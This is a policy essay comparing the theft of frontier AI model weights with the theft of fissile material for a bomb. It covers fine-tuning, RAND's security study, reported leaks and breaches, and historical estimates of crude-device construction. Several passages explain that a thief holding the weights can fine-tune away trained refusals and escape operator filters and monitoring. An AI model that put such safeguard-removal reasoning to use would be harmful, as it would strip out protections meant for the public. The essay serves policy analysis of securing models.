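# Using Stolen AI Model Weights Compared with Building a Bomb from Stolen Fissile Material

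## What a thief holds after each kind of theft

An advanced AI model is stored in very large computer files of numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, guard these files partly for commercial reasons and partly because a criminal group or a hostile government could use a copy to cause harm. Similarly, governments have long guarded highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium because someone who stole enough of either might make a nuclear bomb.

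A thief with stolen uranium still has to build a weapon, while a thief with stolen weights has to find computers and may have to train the model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. People disagree about how much this difference matters. If a thief can cause harm with little further work, most of the protection has to come before the theft.

### Model weights

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units connected to one another. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection, and a large model has many billions of them. Before training, the weights are random and the network produces gibberish. During training, the developer feeds the network text, images or other data. The network makes a prediction (for text, usually the next word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction.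 After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming, chemistry and anything else that helped with the predictions.

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting weights fit on ordinary hard drives. In its study of how to secure model weights, the policy research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that those of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage.

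Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the chips, memory and power it takes are the model's inference compute. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers fine-tune their own models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing them.

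Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Some, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights, and a thief who copies the weights gets them too. A company that runs a model for its customers can add others, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or monitoring that leads it to close suspicious accounts. These run on the company's own computers, so they don't restrict a thief who runs the model elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many safeguards in deployed systems are built into the weights, which leaves the thief with some work to do if they get in the way.

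An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control how people deal with the helper, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

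### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) names uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the main materials of concern. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, in which uranium-235 makes up a large share, or plutonium that has been separated from the spent reactor fuel in which it forms. "Fissile material" here means highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

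Neither uranium-235 nor plutonium occurs in nature in a usable state. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and is only about one per cent heavier. Enrichment plants use that difference in mass to separate the two, nowadays usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises the concentration of uranium-235 slightly. Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor, then extracted by dissolving the radioactive fuel in a heavily shielded plant. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, the factories for these two materials accounted for roughly four-fifths of the spending, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only a few per cent.

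So far, only states have built plants that make material for nuclear weapons. A terrorist group would have to steal the material or find a state willing to supply it. There is a lot of it to guard. One US-Russian programme alone eliminated 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium by diluting it into reactor fuel, according to the National Academies.

### Where the theft cuts in

Each path from raw inputs to harm has a point at which the thief enters it.

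- Uranium ore → enrichment, or a reactor and a separation plant → fissile material → **theft** → design and construction of a device → transport → detonation
- Data, chips and research → training → model weights → **theft** → inference, with fine-tuning if safeguards are in the way → use of the outputs → harm

In both cases, the thief skips the hardest step. The National Academies call acquiring enough fissile material the most significant barrier to an improvised nuclear device, their term for a crude nuclear explosive made from stolen or diverted material. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, makes the stronger claim that access to a model's weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

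That is about right for someone who only wants to use the model, but less so for someone who wants to become a developer. The weights do not come with the data, training code or experience needed to build a successor, and a stolen model falls behind as its owner releases better ones. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival country could erase what may be years of technological disadvantage by stealing weights.

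The paths differ more after the theft. To get a device that would explode, a thief with fissile material must still complete the weaponization steps, which involve metalwork, explosives and a workable design. According to RAND, a thief with model weights needs two other things to abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. One is inference compute, whose cost RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the plan of the network that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from them.

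RAND's list ends when the thief has a model they can abuse, before any harm has been done. The model may be able to do much of the work of breaking into computer networks, but somebody would still have to make a biological weapon in a laboratory. A fair comparison with the bomb therefore has to count the steps after the model is running as well as the step of getting it to run.

A downstream barrier is anything difficult that a thief must still do after the theft before harm can follow. Some of these barriers are natural, such as the difficulty of machining plutonium. Others are deliberate, such as use controls, the locks inside a nuclear warhead that prevent unauthorized detonation. Both kinds can contribute to defence in depth, which means layering protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI model trained to refuse harmful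 requests and placed behind input filters, output filters and content monitors. All of these layers except the trained refusals work only while the model stays on its operator's systems.

### Four things to steal

Fissile material is only one of the things that a nuclear thief might take, and the other possibilities help to place weights.

| What the thief takes | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|
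| Fissile material | A device |
| Nuclear design secrets | The fissile material |
| A complete warhead | The means to unlock it |
| Model weights | Computers, and perhaps some fine-tuning |

Soviet atomic espionage is the best-known theft of design secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved a year or two, but the Soviet Union still had to secure uranium, build a production reactor in the Urals, start it up in 1948 and extract the plutonium.

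The Soviet case is a precedent for the theft of training methods or a model's architecture, not for the theft of weights. RAND describes such knowledge as small enough for an engineer to carry out of a company in their head. A thief who has the weights has the result of training, while one who has only the methods or architecture must still gather the data, obtain the chips and pay for the training.

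A complete warhead is also a finished product. The National Academies think that use controls would probably prevent a group that stole one without inside help from detonating it, although they add that little is publicly known about such controls outside the United States. The group might then take the warhead apart for its fissile material, but it would still have to build a device, as in the table's top row. Weights are like the warhead in that their owner has already built them. They also do nothing until someone loads them onto a computer, and a large model needs specialised hardware.

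The table shows what is missing and leaves open how hard it is to get. That depends heavily on who the thief is.

### A state and a non-state group

The two kinds of thief that matter most for this comparison are a state with its own data centres or weapons laboratories and a non-state group such as a terrorist organisation or criminal gang.

A stolen batch of fissile material is a modest gain for a state that already enriches uranium, because it can make more. Design secrets can be worth a lot to it, as they were to the Soviet Union. Weights are worth even more if the state has data centres to run them in, which are the main thing the table lists as missing. Such a state also has engineers who can fine-tune a model.

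A bomb design is useless to a non-state group that cannot get fissile material, the one ingredient it could not make for itself. A group that stole the material would still have to turn it into a weapon with whatever people and workshops it had. The National Academies judge that state assistance of any kind would substantially increase the likelihood that a terrorist group could make a reliable device. A group that stole model weights would have to rent, buy or steal computing power. Criminals already steal a form of it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to AI models and often resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The hackers can use someone else's running model only until the victim cuts them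 off, which is much less than owning a copy, but this shows that a shortage of legitimate computing accounts need not stop criminals.

The thieves most able to steal well-guarded weights probably also have the least left to do after the theft. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Those attackers are mostly states. A non-state group is more likely to get frontier weights through an owner's carelessness or second-hand, for instance if a state's copy leaked.

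### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft as of December 2025, but RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In 2023 a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers appeared online for anyone to download. In early 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In both cases, people who had been allowed access apparently passed the files on.

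The closest reported event to a theft since then was at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, Fireworks discovered that intruders had used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The company later said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig reports that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated cybercriminal group. Later that month, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own workload there. Neither incident is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and Fireworks' published findings do not identify the incomplete models or establish that anyone copied their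 weights out. The first breach does show that a non-state group got close to such files at a hosting company, outside the laboratories that train frontier models.

Accusations of AI theft between the United States and China mostly concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, rather than the theft of weights. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" distillation. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* also reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese government rejects the American accusations. A firm that distils a model never holds the original weights and has to do its own training, so it skips less of the work than a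 weight thief would. But in the same week as the agencies' accusation, Google's threat analysts named model weights among the targets that hackers value.

The lack of a confirmed case of weight theft is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. Unlike stealing a warhead, copying a file leaves the original in place, so an intelligence service that used its copy quietly might give the owner little reason to look. Without a confirmed case, nobody can study what thieves have done with stolen weights. The best substitute is the open-weight model, because a person who downloads one holds much the same thing as a thief would. However, a thief would get a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by somewhat less than a year. The stolen model might also have been trained on dangerous material that a developer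 planning to publish its weights can remove from the training data beforehand.

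## Three views of how different the two thefts are

Some people regard a copy of the weights as close to a finished weapon, so they think stealing the weights is much worse than stealing fissile material. Others think the two thefts are alike, because in both the thief has got past the hardest step. A third group doubts that stolen weights are worth so much, since the thief must still pay to run the model and find a way to use its answers to cause harm. Few of these people compare the two thefts directly, and they often have different kinds of thief in mind.

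### Weights as a finished capability

The economic case comes from RAND, whose researchers describe the weights as the culmination of everything that makes an advanced model hard to build, including chips, data and improvements in training algorithms. In 2024 they cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, then Google's most capable model. A thief avoids all of this. At RAND's price for inference, a million tokens (about 750,000 words) would cost less than $5, so GPT-4's training bill would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief with a few rented machines would probably pay more per token than a company running a busy data centre, but even a much higher price would leave most of the gap between training and running costs.

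Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, put the argument more bluntly in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He estimated that a thief skips at least hundreds of millions of dollars of work, and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure. He accepted that the thief would need some understanding of machine learning and might have to find out the exact architecture, but he called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. He thought that neither the company's monitoring nor the model's trained refusals would hold the thief back for long, leaving almost nothing to prevent abuse.

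His interviewer asked whether newer models would soon make the stolen one obsolete. Nevo thought obsolescence mattered for a country that wanted the best models for economic growth, although the theft might still put that country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It mattered much less for someone who wanted to do "something terrible", because a model that is good enough to help with that stays good enough after its owner releases a better one.

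Nevo starts with a model that evaluators already know to be dangerous, and argues that a thief would face few obstacles to using it fully. How much harm that use would allow is a separate question. Someone could accept his argument about access and still think that today's models add little to what criminals can already do.

A second argument concerns what happens to the copy after the theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a national security policy for advanced AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They class model weights with other sensitive information about weapons of mass destruction, such as the protocols for making a biological weapon. Once someone publishes such a "cookbook", they write, it is "irreversibly proliferated", and anyone can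 exploit it indefinitely. The same would be true of published weights.

A thief can give away copies of stolen weights and still have them, whereas a thief who gives away half of some fissile material has only half left. The police might recover the other half, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an adversary could remove a stolen model's safeguards and improve its abilities in harmful fields. Someone who steals uranium would need an enrichment plant to improve it.

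For these reasons, they worry more about publication than about theft by a rival superpower. They think terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons, and publication would give terrorists the model. They also doubt that any company could keep out the most capable intelligence services without crippling its own research, so they aim for security that would stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders. They therefore think the theft itself matters less than what the thief does with the file afterwards, and that a state that keeps its stolen copy to itself does much less damage than an activist who posts one online.

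In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay about AI systems that might soon do the work of AI researchers, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared stealing model weights to Nazi Germany getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He argued that a rival could match years of work and enormous spending by stealing one file.

He had in mind a state, above all China, stealing a model more capable than any that existed when he wrote. The comparison to duplicate bombs fits that case in two ways, because the thief skips every stage of the work and the owner still has the original. But it is misleading about use. A duplicate bomb would have been ready to drop, whereas the amount of research a state could get from a copied automated researcher would depend on how much its data centres could support.

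### The hard part comes first in both cases

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared released weights to fissile material. Most groups can't make a nuclear bomb because the material is hard to get. Similarly, most groups can't have a powerful AI model because training one costs too much, and a developer that publishes the weights removes that obstacle for everyone.

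Hinton has made the AI half of this argument many times. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, he called publishing weights "crazy" because criminals could fine-tune them for cyberattacks. Buntz (2024), who reported the speech in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, notes that training a large language model can cost more than $100 million, far more than most criminal gangs could afford. In December 2024, Hinton applied the argument to biology, saying in an interview for the Nobel Prize's website (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*) that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design viruses like the one that causes Covid, and that releasing the weights of large models makes such misuse much easier.

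In this comparison, fine-tuning a stolen model corresponds to turning stolen fissile material into a bomb. Hinton claims that a criminal who has the weights could do the remaining work, but could not have trained the model.

The nuclear half of the argument has support from people who study nuclear weapons. The National Academies rank acquiring the material as the greatest barrier to an improvised nuclear device, and the nuclear-security researchers Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier consider it plausible that a capable terrorist group with enough material could make a crude bomb. Muth (2025) goes further in *Open-Source Nukes*, arguing that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material protect the world more than any secrecy about how to build a weapon. He presents this as a minority perspective, though the unusual part is probably his relaxed attitude to secrecy, since the importance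 of custody is widely accepted.

If Hinton is right, AI security has a good precedent. Governments already guard fissile material on the assumption that a thief might be able to do the rest of the work of building a bomb, and companies could take the same approach to model weights.

However, a step can be small relative to the others and still be hard. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, so the few per cent spent on designing the bombs still came to tens of millions of dollars. Later bomb-makers can draw on published physics and would need much less, but even that could be too much for a terrorist cell. Knowing that the material is the main obstacle therefore does not show how hard it is to build a bomb after obtaining it, which is what the comparison with stolen weights depends on.

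Hinton was also talking about publication, so his argument applies only partly to theft. Publication makes the weights available to everyone at once, including thousands of groups that could never have stolen them, such as the criminals in his examples. Theft does this only if the thief sells, leaks or publishes the weights.

Hinton made a stronger comparison in Toronto in February 2024, when he said that open-sourcing big models was like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). This remark is closer to Aschenbrenner's duplicate bombs, because customers who buy finished weapons have nothing left to build. Hinton may not have meant to choose between a bomb and its main ingredient, since he was arguing against publication and either comparison supports that argument.

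### What the thief would still lack

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, doubts that running costs will stay negligible. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he points out that developers increasingly get better results by having a model do more computation each time it works on a problem. If the most impressive abilities require a great deal of computation, a thief with the weights but few chips has a much weaker system than the owner. RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens could stay the same while the number of tokens needed for a hard task rose enormously.

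Thieves also differ in what they want. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee considers the possible motives and finds several weak. He argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If it stole an unreleased model, OpenAI could release the model and undercut the thief. He also argues that the state would learn little about how to build the next model, unless OpenAI had trained the stolen one on the company's internal documents. In that case, the thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them.

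Selling the file to another government looks more promising. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more, but doubts the file would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind the frontier. Bengio and colleagues estimated a longer lag, which would make a stolen frontier model more valuable than he supposes here.

Banerjee agrees with Nevo, however, that a thief could fine-tune the safeguards away and use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. He also sees value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and gives the hypothetical example of a lagging country copying and running a model that makes its owner's research five times faster. The post therefore gives good reasons to think that a thief would find it hard to become a successful AI company, but almost none of them apply to a thief who wants to cause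 harm.

AI Frontiers' commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison most thoroughly, arguing that AI is "not a weapon at all". It describes AI as a general-purpose technology whose applications are mostly commercial and whose military uses include many tasks such as supporting decisions. The commentary accepts that a model might give unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction, but in June 2025 it considered it uncertain whether this danger was real or hypothetical. Even if the danger is real, it argues, AI is only one of several things that can help a country get such weapons. Another is having more people with doctorates in physics, which are not regulated like weapons.

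They also contrast the value of the two technologies to a state. Even one old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so having one at all matters most. The value of an AI model rises gradually with its performance, as with engines or aircraft. If that is right, how much a thief gains by stealing a model depends on what the thief could already get. They make the related point that controlling the few best models achieves less where open-weight models are good enough for illicit purposes.

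The commentary's argument about open-weight models concerns how much the theft adds. It is easy to confuse with Ord's argument about running costs, which concerns how much work the thief has left. If a stolen model were only slightly better than one available for free, the theft would matter little even if the thief could use the model within an hour. A model far ahead of anything public might be very valuable even if it took months to put to work.

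The statement that AI is not a weapon also proves less than it seems to, because a technology can have mostly peaceful uses and still make one kind of attack much easier. Ammonium nitrate fertiliser is not a weapon either, but bombers have used it after some preparation. The commentary is more persuasive as a reminder that a model has to act through something else, such as a computer network or a laboratory, before anyone comes to harm.

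One argument in the commentary also supports the people it opposes. According to the commentary, nuclear-style controls would fail partly because AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few countries can keep from everyone else. That is equally a reason to fear theft, because a thief who has the weights may need nothing else that governments can easily withhold.

### Which part of AI resembles uranium

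Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with AI Frontiers and say that such an input does exist, namely AI chips. They want to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", with export licences, inspections and records of where each chip is. Like enriched uranium, the chips are intricate and expensive to make. They also argue that computing power largely determines an AI system's capability, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. Their plan covers weights separately, in the part about protecting information.

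Taken literally, this would make stealing weights resemble stealing a bomb design. The thief would have valuable knowledge but lack the controlled material, as the Soviet Union did in 1945, and would still face a strong barrier after the theft. Yet the same authors write that having the weights is enough to use, modify and misuse a model without its developer's oversight.

The two statements are compatible if the thief's needs are small. Someone who wants to run a single copy of a model needs far fewer chips than the developer used to train it, and can rent them by the hour, whereas no legitimate business rents out enriched uranium. A state that wants thousands of copies working on military research needs many chips, and export controls could hold it back. The analogy between chips and uranium therefore works quite well for training and large-scale use, but poorly for a small group with a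 stolen file. Controls meant to stop rivals from building huge chip clusters would do little against such a group unless they also covered ordinary rentals.

Other writers instead compare training a model to enriching uranium. Sastry and colleagues (2024) do so in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, as does *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions. In this version, the chips correspond to unenriched uranium. The weights, which training produces, correspond to enriched uranium, as they do in Hinton's version.

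Sastry and colleagues nevertheless see "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". Information about nuclear weapon design is easy to copy and share, but historically it has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. Fissile material is much closer to being enough, but nobody can copy it. Weights have two properties that no single nuclear item combines. They are as easy to copy as a design, and they let a person with moderate expertise in machine learning bypass the computing power that training requires.

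This may be the best reason for treating the theft of weights as a new kind of problem. It holds even if building a bomb from stolen material is fairly easy, because building the bomb would still use up the material.

### How far researchers have taken the comparison

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology at length but have said very little about this difference. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy for lessons about governing AI. They cover the early years of both technologies, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz mentions once, when describing the work of Sastry and colleagues, that released weights have no nuclear parallel, and she treats this as a limit on attempts to govern AI through its hardware.

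Later in the review she lists the main differences that researchers have noticed, including AI's intangible nature, the speed of its progress, the leading role of private companies, the difficulty of verifying agreements and the lack of consensus about its risks. She does not list the work that a thief must do after the theft. The intangibility of software comes closest, but the researchers she cites on that point mostly write about inspectors, who would find code harder to monitor than uranium.

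She does discuss theft in her account of Soviet atomic espionage. She cites a 2022 study by Ord, which found that spying had undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and concluded that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak in a similar way. That conclusion concerns ideas, which a rival must still turn into a working system. She also briefly mentions "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the use controls in American warheads, when describing a study of cooperation on nuclear safety.

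The gap may partly reflect how Hatz chose the works. Her examples of search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation", but none refers to theft or nuclear terrorism. She also included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory, which would have excluded computer security research that did not discuss nuclear history. Her review is still good evidence that people who use nuclear precedents to think about AI have concentrated on treaties, inspections and rivalry between states.

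Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it can teach us that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The theft of weights may well be such a case. If nuclear security has benefited from the difficulty of building a bomb, AI companies that copy its methods may get less protection than they expect.

### Where the views part

Aschenbrenner was thinking of theft by a rival superpower, Hinton of theft by criminals and lone fanatics, and Banerjee mostly of theft by states. If all three had the same kind of thief in mind, much of their disagreement would disappear, but four factual questions would remain.

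How different the two thefts are depends partly on how hard it is to build a bomb from stolen material. If a competent group with enough uranium would probably succeed, the two thefts could be similar even if Nevo is entirely right about weights. If most groups would fail, the nuclear thief faces a serious barrier that the weight thief may not, and Hinton's comparison with fissile material makes stolen weights sound safer than they are.

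A thief must also be able to run the model. Nevo called the cost of running it negligible in 2024, but Ord expects it to matter more as models do more computation for each task. Both may be right about different uses, since a person can get answers to a few hundred questions with little computing power, while a state would need a lot to automate its weapons laboratories.

There is less open disagreement about safeguards, because Nevo, Hinton, Banerjee, and Hendrycks and colleagues all assume that a thief can train them away. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some AI systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round their protections. But those protections included filters on requests and answers, which are not part of the stolen weights, and the people testing them were trying to trick the model and could not alter its weights. If a developer found a way to make refusals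 survive fine-tuning, a stolen model would be more like a warhead with a working lock.

The widest disagreement is over what it takes to get from a running model to actual harm. Hinton expects AI to make it relatively easy to design dangerous viruses, while a 2025 AI Frontiers article left open whether such risks were real. The answer probably depends on the kind of harm, since a model can do more of the work in a cyberattack than in making a virus.

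## From stolen fissile material to a working bomb

A group that has stolen enough fissile material for a bomb, and escaped with it, must still process the material into a suitable form, settle on a design, make the parts, assemble them and deliver the device to a target. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn et al., 2011) outlines these steps. Bunn's six co-authors included retired Russian generals and former American nuclear and intelligence officials.

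They warned against thinking only about the design, because somebody also has to build the device, and a capable machinist might matter as much as a nuclear scientist. In their view, experts disagree partly about whether a terrorist group could find all the specialists it needed, keep them on the project long enough, and keep the work secret.

### The case that a capable group could succeed

The best-known figure in this debate comes from a 1998 US Department of Defense report, which attributed "90 percent of the overall difficulty in making a nuclear weapon" to producing the fissile material. Bunn and Wier (2006) use it in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* to argue that a thief skips most of the work. The department also put material production at more than 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, somewhat above the four-fifths spent on the factories alone.

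The figure compares two parts of a country's effort and does not measure a thief's chance of success. The department also judged that chance directly, and thought that terrorist groups with fissile material could "likely" produce a device that would explode with a significant nuclear yield.

Bunn and Wier were more cautious. They thought a nuclear attack might be one of the most difficult missions a terrorist group could attempt, but saw little reason to be confident that a sophisticated group with enough material would fail. Someone can agree with them and still think such a group would probably fail, but their point is that governments should not rely on that.

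They argue that a terrorist's bomb doesn't have to be a good one. An army wants a weapon that is safe to store, explodes with a predictable force and fits on a missile or aircraft. A terrorist group might settle for a single device that fits in a truck and may not work. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said that people who say building a nuclear weapon is easy are very wrong, but that people who say building a crude device is very difficult are "even more wrong".

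The National Academies agree that expertise is not the main obstacle, but they expect a home-made device to be less reliable than a state's, with a less predictable yield and a higher risk of going off by accident. They still estimate that one exploding in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The unreliability reduces the chance of a successful attack much more than it reduces the harm if the attack succeeds.

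Estimates of the effort vary. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that a small group with no access to secret documents could possibly design and build a crude device. At a minimum, the group would need one person who could understand the technical literature in several fields and one versatile technician. The equipment would cost less than $1 million, or a little over $5 million today.

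Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis, two weapons experts, made a more detailed estimate in *Foreign Policy* in 2006. According to Discover's *Crazy to Worry, or Crazy Not To?*, they estimated that the job would take a year, just under twenty trained professionals and about $5.5 million. The cost of the uranium was the most uncertain item. Waterman (2006), reporting on the article for the news agency UPI, quotes their caveat that terrorists would not find the job "either easy or inexpensive".

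The two estimates differ most in the number of people required. The 1977 figure is the fewest who could conceivably manage it, whereas Zimmerman and Lewis described a properly staffed project. The difference matters because each additional recruit might make a mistake, lose heart or talk to the police. Money looks like a smaller problem, since a few million dollars is beyond most terrorist cells but well within the means of the richest groups.

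When Joe Biden chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he asked the three American weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the fissile material could make a crude bomb. The laboratories said yes. A few months later they built a device, without the nuclear material, entirely from parts that anyone could buy legally, and showed it to the senators in a secure hearing room. The demonstration is good evidence that controls on the other parts would not stop a bomb-maker. It is weaker evidence that terrorists could do the work, since the builders were among the most experienced in the world.

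### The Nth Country Experiment

The most famous test of whether outsiders could design a bomb took place at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, between 1964 and 1967. By then, four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered which would be next. The laboratory named the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country that might be. It wanted to know whether a few able physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone.

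The laboratory began with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them later, and Pipkorn eventually left for other work at the laboratory. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified American documents, the managers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could hint at an answer through a facial expression. The rules required a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers and that would noticeably change its relations with other countries.

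They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem and a better first step for a country that wanted to develop its weapons further. After about three years they had a design they considered credible without an explosive test. Dobson and Selden then travelled around the country briefing government officials on the project.

It is less clear whether the bomb would have worked. Dobson remembered James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, telling him that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. Bunn and Wier also treat the design as a success. But F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who reviewed it for the laboratory at the time, thought the physicists' confidence in their expected yield was unwarranted. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes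 the historian Alex Wellerstein, who found nothing in the project's summary report suggesting that anyone but the young physicists expected the weapon to work as planned. Censors have removed so much from the published documents that outsiders cannot settle the question.

Even a complete success would have left the later stages untested. The "hypothetical test" that ended the project was an assessment on paper, and nobody made any of the parts. The physicists also assumed that they were working for a government, and in one appendix they assumed that the country had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops able to produce five to ten weapons a year. Dobson and Selden themselves worked for a government laboratory, had access to its computers and didn't have to hide from anyone.

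The three physicists were also unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also doubted that a few pages of blueprints could pass on the ability to make a bomb. Some of that ability is what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement people acquire by doing the work alongside others who already know how.

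The experiment therefore suggests only that secrecy about bomb design gave less protection than many people had assumed, even in the 1960s. Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources, but very few groups have ever met that description.

### The case that most groups would fail

Karl-Heinz Kamp, a German security analyst, argued in 1996 that it was naive to think terrorists could easily build a bomb. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*, he pointed out that countries with vast resources and expertise, such as Iraq, had tried and failed. He added that obtaining fissile material was only one step, and bomb-makers would also need knowledge of physics, chemistry, metallurgy and electronics.

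Bunn and Wier reply that Kamp confuses producing fissile material with building a bomb from it. Iraq spent billions of dollars trying to produce the material, and a thief would not have to. They also think that Kamp, like other sceptics, fails to distinguish a reliable military weapon from a crude device. The first reply greatly weakens the example of Iraq, because Iraq's difficulty in producing the material tells us little about how hard the later stages are. But Kamp's point about expertise doesn't depend on Iraq, and to answer it Bunn and Wier have to rely on the official studies and design exercises. They also disagree with him less than the exchange suggests. In *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), they wrote that building a bomb would be "a great challenge" even after a group had acquired the material.

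The political scientist John Mueller has made a broader case for scepticism since *The Atomic Terrorist* (Mueller 2008). He argues that a group must get past a long series of obstacles, and that failure at any of them would end the project. Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, puts the number of steps at 20 and credits them to Michael Levi, another analyst of nuclear terrorism. Even if a group might manage any one of them, its chance of managing them all could be tiny.

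A later version of Mueller's case, published by the Cato Institute, describes the obstacles in detail. Several come before or during the theft. The terrorists must find corrupt insiders, pay them and the middlemen, and make sure that what they receive is usable. These obstacles may explain why nobody has managed to steal enough material, but they don't help to measure how hard the material is to use. To measure that, we have to consider only the steps in Mueller's chain that come after the theft.

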